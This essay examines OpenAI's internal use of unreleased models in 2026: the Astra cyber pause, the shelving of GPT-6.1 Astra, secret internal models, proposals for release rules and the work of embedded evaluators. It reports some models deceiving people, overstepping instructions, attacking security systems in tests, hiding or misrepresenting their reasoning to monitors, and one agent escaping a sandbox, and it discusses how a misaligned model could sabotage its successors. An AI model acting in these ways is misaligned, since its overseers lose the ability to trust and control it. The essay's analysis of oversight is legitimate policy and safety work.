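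On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, was Critical in cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It said it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and would test the model with government agencies and selected safety organizations. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government that it planned to delay the release.

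This is the best evidence in the record against Kokotajlo's prediction that a company will brief the White House and leave the public uninformed. OpenAI told the public about a dangerous ability within a day of deciding that it might exist, and gave transparency as its reason. But OpenAI meant to sell Astra, so it would soon have had to describe the model anyway.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

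The two-week pause in training matters, although it was short, because it held back OpenAI's own progress too. If a company only delays a release, it can keep improving the model, so the gap between what its staff use and what the public uses will grow. But OpenAI told the public about the pause only afterwards, and it restarted the large run on August 28.

On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level, but that its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also designed a test in which the models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this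 in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did.

These are large improvements, though a model that can break into well-defended systems still complied with about one request in twelve in the first test. OpenAI also relied on further safeguards, including classifiers that check how people use the model and monitors that can stop it. OpenAI itself judged whether all these protections were enough.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the warning. Axios reported that organizations in a program called Daybreak Access got it first and that OpenAI promised it to paying customers within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. The period of less than four weeks can't be compared with GPT-4's seven months, because the August notice did not include the dates when Astra finished training or first became available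 to staff.

### A stronger model than the one on sale

In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed." On September 8, five days after releasing it, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The solution came from an internal model that OpenAI said was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*.

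OpenAI's own account, which Willison (2026) quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, shows that the company was already using this better model when the first customers got Astra. On September 1, OpenAI heard rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. It decided to try its internal model on all the open ones, partly because of a "step change" in the model's performance. The model's agents reached their Navier–Stokes result on September 5, about 88 hours after the first of them started.

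On October 6, OpenAI published many more results from the internal model, which had tried about 4,000 problems. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, which also gave the number of problems tried. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service anyone can buy. It also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and computer-checkable versions of many proofs, and wrote that it was "working to responsibly release the model".

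The model was still unreleased in late November, at least twelve weeks after OpenAI had begun using it on these problems. That is a long time for outsiders to be behind, given that the company released new flagship models in September and November. The public announcement came sooner, a week after the Millennium effort began, though the model itself may have been much older. Competition probably sped up the announcement, because OpenAI began the effort after hearing that others had got there first, and it could get credit for a proof only by publishing it.

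In October, OpenAI mainly disclosed what the model had achieved. In the announcement, it gave no Preparedness Framework rating and did not say what else staff were using the model for. Mathematicians could read the proofs, but they could not give the model their own problems or find out where it failed. In March 2025, OpenAI had described releasing what an AI developed, but not the AI itself, as one way to handle a risky system. It had now done this for mathematics on a large scale, whether or not danger was the reason.

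### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on September 28, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them.

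OpenAI's annual developer conference opened the next day, and Altman avoided the subject in his keynote, AsiaOne reported. The company still released GPT-6.1 Sol, a less advanced model from the same generation. The industry was under pressure to slow down that month (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026), so holding the model back may also have been useful publicity. But giving up a flagship model weeks before launch costs money, and OpenAI's own researchers had raised the faults it described. The decision is the clearest case of the company doing what Altman said in 2023 it would do if the risks of a release outweighed the benefits.

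It is weaker as evidence about disclosure, since a newspaper reported the decision first. OpenAI may have meant to announce it anyway.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks later, on November 17. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that paying ChatGPT users and developers got it the same day. In OpenAI's comparison with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model it had released, the new model scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. The step was therefore fairly small for the public, which is what iterative deployment is supposed to produce.

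OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In the 2025 version of the framework, a High rating for self-improvement means that the model helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as if each had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

The ratings come from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a long safety document that also has a section on how OpenAI deployed the model internally. OpenAI published it on the day it released the model. OpenAI had also promised to publish the details of GPT-6 Astra's safety tests on launch day. If OpenAI publishes its fullest account of a model at release, it may never publish one for a model it doesn't release.

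### What employees told Axios

A week after the GPT-6.2 launch, the Axios report *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some of the most advanced internal models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. According to the sources, insiders were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep future ones for internal use only, and some wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

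An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but did not confirm or deny the gap or the debate. Slower releases would widen the gap unless OpenAI also slowed its internal work. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed the issue more directly, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The sources were anonymous, many were alarmed, and Mills did not separate the claims about OpenAI from those about Anthropic. "Far more powerful" is also hard to measure in months or test scores. But the central claim fits what OpenAI has published about its mathematics model. Outsiders cannot tell whether the employees meant that model or others that OpenAI has never mentioned.

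The whole record has the same problem. OpenAI has withheld several models and has often disclosed them, once within a day of finding a possible danger. But it was preparing to sell most of these models or had impressive results to show from them, and in two cases another company or a newspaper revealed them first. If staff used a model only for AI research, with no launch planned and no accident to explain, the public would not have learned of it in any of these ways, and it would be missing from the table.

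## Should OpenAI use models that it will not release, and who can check?

In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki made it a goal to build an automated AI researcher, which could do its job without customers. OpenAI has less reason to sell such a system than it had to sell ChatGPT, so the argument over gradual release is now largely about what OpenAI does with its models before releasing them, or instead of releasing them.

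OpenAI's researchers already give AI agents a lot of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* summarized measurements of the company's research organization that OpenAI published on September 6. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customers' prices. Agents still did very little high-level planning, and a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. Agents can't yet do everything OpenAI wants from an AI researcher, but the company no longer uses its models internally just to test them before a launch.

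OpenAI stressed that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", as Fortune reported. Those people work for OpenAI.

### What would the leaders limit?

Altman told TIME in August 2026 that it was a good time to slow down. OpenAI had just paused parts of its work on Astra, a model it said it would eventually release, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The remark alone commits OpenAI to very little, because slowing down could mean slowing training, internal use or only releases.

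Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote more specifically that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which is a limit on training. His main worry was that OpenAI is losing its best way of checking what its models are doing, which is to read the reasoning they write out before they act. Models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He wanted policies like the Preparedness Framework to become mandatory safety standards for continued development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

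He did not propose to stop using unreleased models for research. He wanted increasingly automated research to work on alignment, and he wrote that OpenAI was focusing on recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He added that he did not think researchers should collectively choose to greatly accelerate the field. He did not promise in the essay that OpenAI would tell the public about a model it held back. In the post with the measurements, OpenAI argued for a rule requiring it and its rivals to publish their progress toward recursive self-improvement, but it had not committed to keep publishing without one.

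Restricting one dangerous model may do a lot for security but barely reduce a company's total AI work. The measurements show that in the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments in August, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Its allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of that drop.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki proposed a limit that rival companies could share. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower score means a better model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that scores on OpenAI's logarithmic scale fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the company's newest models.

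Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but wrote that he does not know what they will be. Developers would promise not to cross a common limit until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading the models' reasoning. This would restrict training whatever a company planned to do with the model. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki also asked developers to agree on shared transparency standards and on how to evaluate such models "by the time they are first used." A model's first users are the company's own staff, so the agreement would be due before any public release. He did not specify in that passage whether the public or only other developers would see the results.

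Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. A company could therefore build a much better automated researcher without getting any closer to the limit. Davidmanheim added that Anthropic's models divide words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score per piece and would make them look closer to a shared limit than they are. Pachocki said that the limits should also rest on "other measurements", which could fix some of these problems.

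Mowshowitz noted that the scores OpenAI published include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said this was more than Anthropic had shared. Outsiders now know that a stronger model exists and roughly how well it predicts text. They can't tell from the score how good the model is at deceiving its monitors, or what OpenAI's staff use it for.

Altman and Brockman went furthest on November 30, when they wrote jointly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of its future. They wrote that a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before its models passed each threshold of ability relative to people. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Twelve days earlier, Altman had said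 that he and Brockman agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

A limit on ability applies to internal models as well as public ones, so this proposal would cover the case that worries Kokotajlo. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. If a company does not disclose its best model, outsiders cannot tell whether it has exceeded the limit.

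Altman and Brockman argued that all companies must follow the same rules, or careful ones will fall behind. They wrote that OpenAI had paused work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost," because an agent had escaped from a training sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Altman has taken employees through three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed, but agreement may be slow. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it was to get every frontier developer to agree. Stanciuc reported that Altman has also said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. If Altman means that, OpenAI could publish its own first limit now and invite the others to join later.

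### The case for keeping a model inside

The most obvious reason to withhold a model is that some users would do harm with it. A company can't vet everyone who pays for ChatGPT the way it can vet a few hundred employees, and a determined stranger can keep rewording a request until a safeguard fails. Pachocki warned that AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems and may help people engineer pathogens. He thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defenses against such dangers. Defenders would benefit from a head start over attackers, which is a reason to give a new model to a few trusted organizations first. But hospitals and power companies have to be able to use a defense, so this isn't a reason to keep the model entirely to the company's own researchers.

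Another reason to withhold a model is that competitors can copy a released one by training on its answers (distillation). Pachocki wrote that when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the model's reasoning from users partly to prevent this, but that protecting the company's ability to monitor that reasoning mattered more. Withholding a model prevents customers from distilling it but does much less to stop thieves from taking the weights, which are on the company's computers either way.

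Mills reported that some people in the industry think the top companies should keep frontier models in-house permanently and give outsiders access through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. Society would still get many of the benefits, but a handful of companies would have the strongest AI to themselves. In April, Altman argued for spreading access widely to avoid this concentration of power.

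Sutskever went further when he left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. The plan was meant to protect its research from commercial pressure and the competition to ship products. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. He also said that even a company that went straight for superintelligence would have to release it in steps, and that other technologies had become safer because people used them, saw them fail and fixed them. He still saw value in staying out of the market's daily competition. His move toward Altman's view is some evidence for it, because he had been the best-known advocate of releasing nothing, though Safe Superintelligence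 also had a commercial interest in keeping its options open.

### Patel's ninety days

On December 2, 2026, in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposed tying a company's internal use of a model to its public release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested a law under which a company must wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help develop a stronger one. Patel would also require the company to keep the model publicly available during the wait. No model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days.

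The rule would apply to the whole industry. A company would not have to release every model it trained, and it could take as long as it needed to make a model honest and to build safeguards against its use for weapons or cyberattacks. Patel would let the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to get ahead while its maker waited. He expects four benefits: developers would learn more about alignment from public use, the public and governments would realize what AI can do, no company could build up an enormous private lead, and the race would ease.

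Patel mainly argues that a model too risky for the public is too risky for AI research. He compares a company that withholds a dangerous model but uses it to build the next one to a dog owner who thinks his dog is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with a baby. A misaligned model inside the data center could poison its successors' training data or leave holes in the sandboxes meant to contain them. The successor could then do everything the current model can, and more. Patel also argues that the problems a company must solve before a release are a subset of those it must solve before it lets a model build another. For example, a company can't trust its monitors to catch a group of rogue agents if they can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon.

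How well this works depends on why the model is risky. A deceptive model that oversteps its instructions, like the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, is at least as dangerous in a research laboratory as in a customer's office, so Patel is right about such models. But a model that faithfully does whatever its user asks, including designing a pathogen, would be reckless to release and might be quite safe among vetted staff. Preventing misuse by millions of strangers is a different problem from supervising a model that follows its instructions, and a company can watch its own agents far more closely than it can watch its customers. The subset claim is therefore too strong, although many of the same monitors serve both purposes.

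Patel expects the gap between companies' internal and public models to widen if nobody intervenes. As in *AI 2027*, the same delay before release would cover more progress once research sped up. He thinks the delay will also grow, because a release requires classifiers, user interfaces, legal review, security arrangements with cloud companies, and extra training in skills such as making slides, none of which advances AI research. Patel thinks AI may be only a year or two from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish, and a company that upsets workers with each new model may prefer to improve its models without releasing them. He also expects the revenue from today's customers to look small next to the reward for reaching superintelligence first.

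He supports this with estimates from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness, in a passage quoted at length in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026). The firm estimated that Anthropic itself accounted for about a third of all use of Claude, its AI model, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. It also estimated that more than 70 percent of Anthropic's computing power went to training, experiments or its own use of Claude. These are an investor's estimates about a different company, though they fit OpenAI's own figures on agents. Heavy internal use also doesn't prove that the models in use are secret, and OpenAI released new flagship models in both September and November.

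The most serious of several objections to the rule is that 90 days of public release without trouble might not be much evidence that a model is safe for AI research. AdamYedidia raised this doubt despite finding the essay very convincing overall. A model with hidden aims could behave well for three months. Patel's exemption makes the problem worse, because if the public version refuses to do frontier research, outsiders cannot test the model on the work that worries him. The objection does not affect his other reasons for the rule, however. Even if the release proved nothing about safety, it would show the public roughly how strong the company's research models were.

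The rule could also lead companies to rush releases. Since the 90 days begin only at release, every week a company spends on safeguards delays its next model by a week, even though Patel wants companies to take that time. A regulator could reduce the temptation to rush by setting a minimum standard for release, but someone independent would have to judge whether a model meets it, and OpenAI's framework now leaves that judgment to OpenAI.

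It is also hard to define what counts as a new model, or as helping to build one. A company could update a model every few days and claim that each version is still the old model. Its engineers might use a new model to fix a billing system, then reuse the code in a training run. A workable law would have to define both and let inspectors examine the company's internal records. It still would not stop developers in countries without such a law from distilling the released models.

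### Who could check?

OpenAI has begun to host some outside evaluators. On September 12, after Anthropic had promised to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, Altman pledged to do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They work within agreed scopes and publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

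Apollo Research's assignment bears most directly on the dispute over internal use. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for models that try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors during training, evaluations and internal deployment, and will examine whether someone reading the models' reasoning could detect these attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job, in which its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception.

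NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought this fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that they lack employee-level access. He noted that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

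Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right is valuable because readers of a reassuring report cannot otherwise know what the assessors were unable to examine. By December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models could act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

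The assessors' published assignments are to examine how models behave and how well OpenAI tests them. Even if the assessors have full access, those assignments do not include telling the public which models OpenAI has. Kokotajlo wanted at least ten thousand outside researchers to have access to every model OpenAI uses internally. Apollo has six people at OpenAI until about March 2027, a year before OpenAI's target for a full automated researcher.

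California's SB 53, one of two state laws that also cover internal use, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send a state office summaries of their assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request, and a developer has to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to outsiders. A developer could therefore comply with the law without telling the public about a model it used only for research.

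New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows the California law and takes effect in January 2027. Its main addition is a shorter deadline for reporting serious safety incidents to the state. Developers must do so within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Neither law requires a company to announce that it has built AGI.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once came closer to that. Under the October 2025 version, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery believed that the agreement no longer includes the AGI definition. If so, the panel probably no longer has a purpose. In any case, the panel would have acted only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could have rejected a premature claim but could not have discovered a system that OpenAI kept secret.
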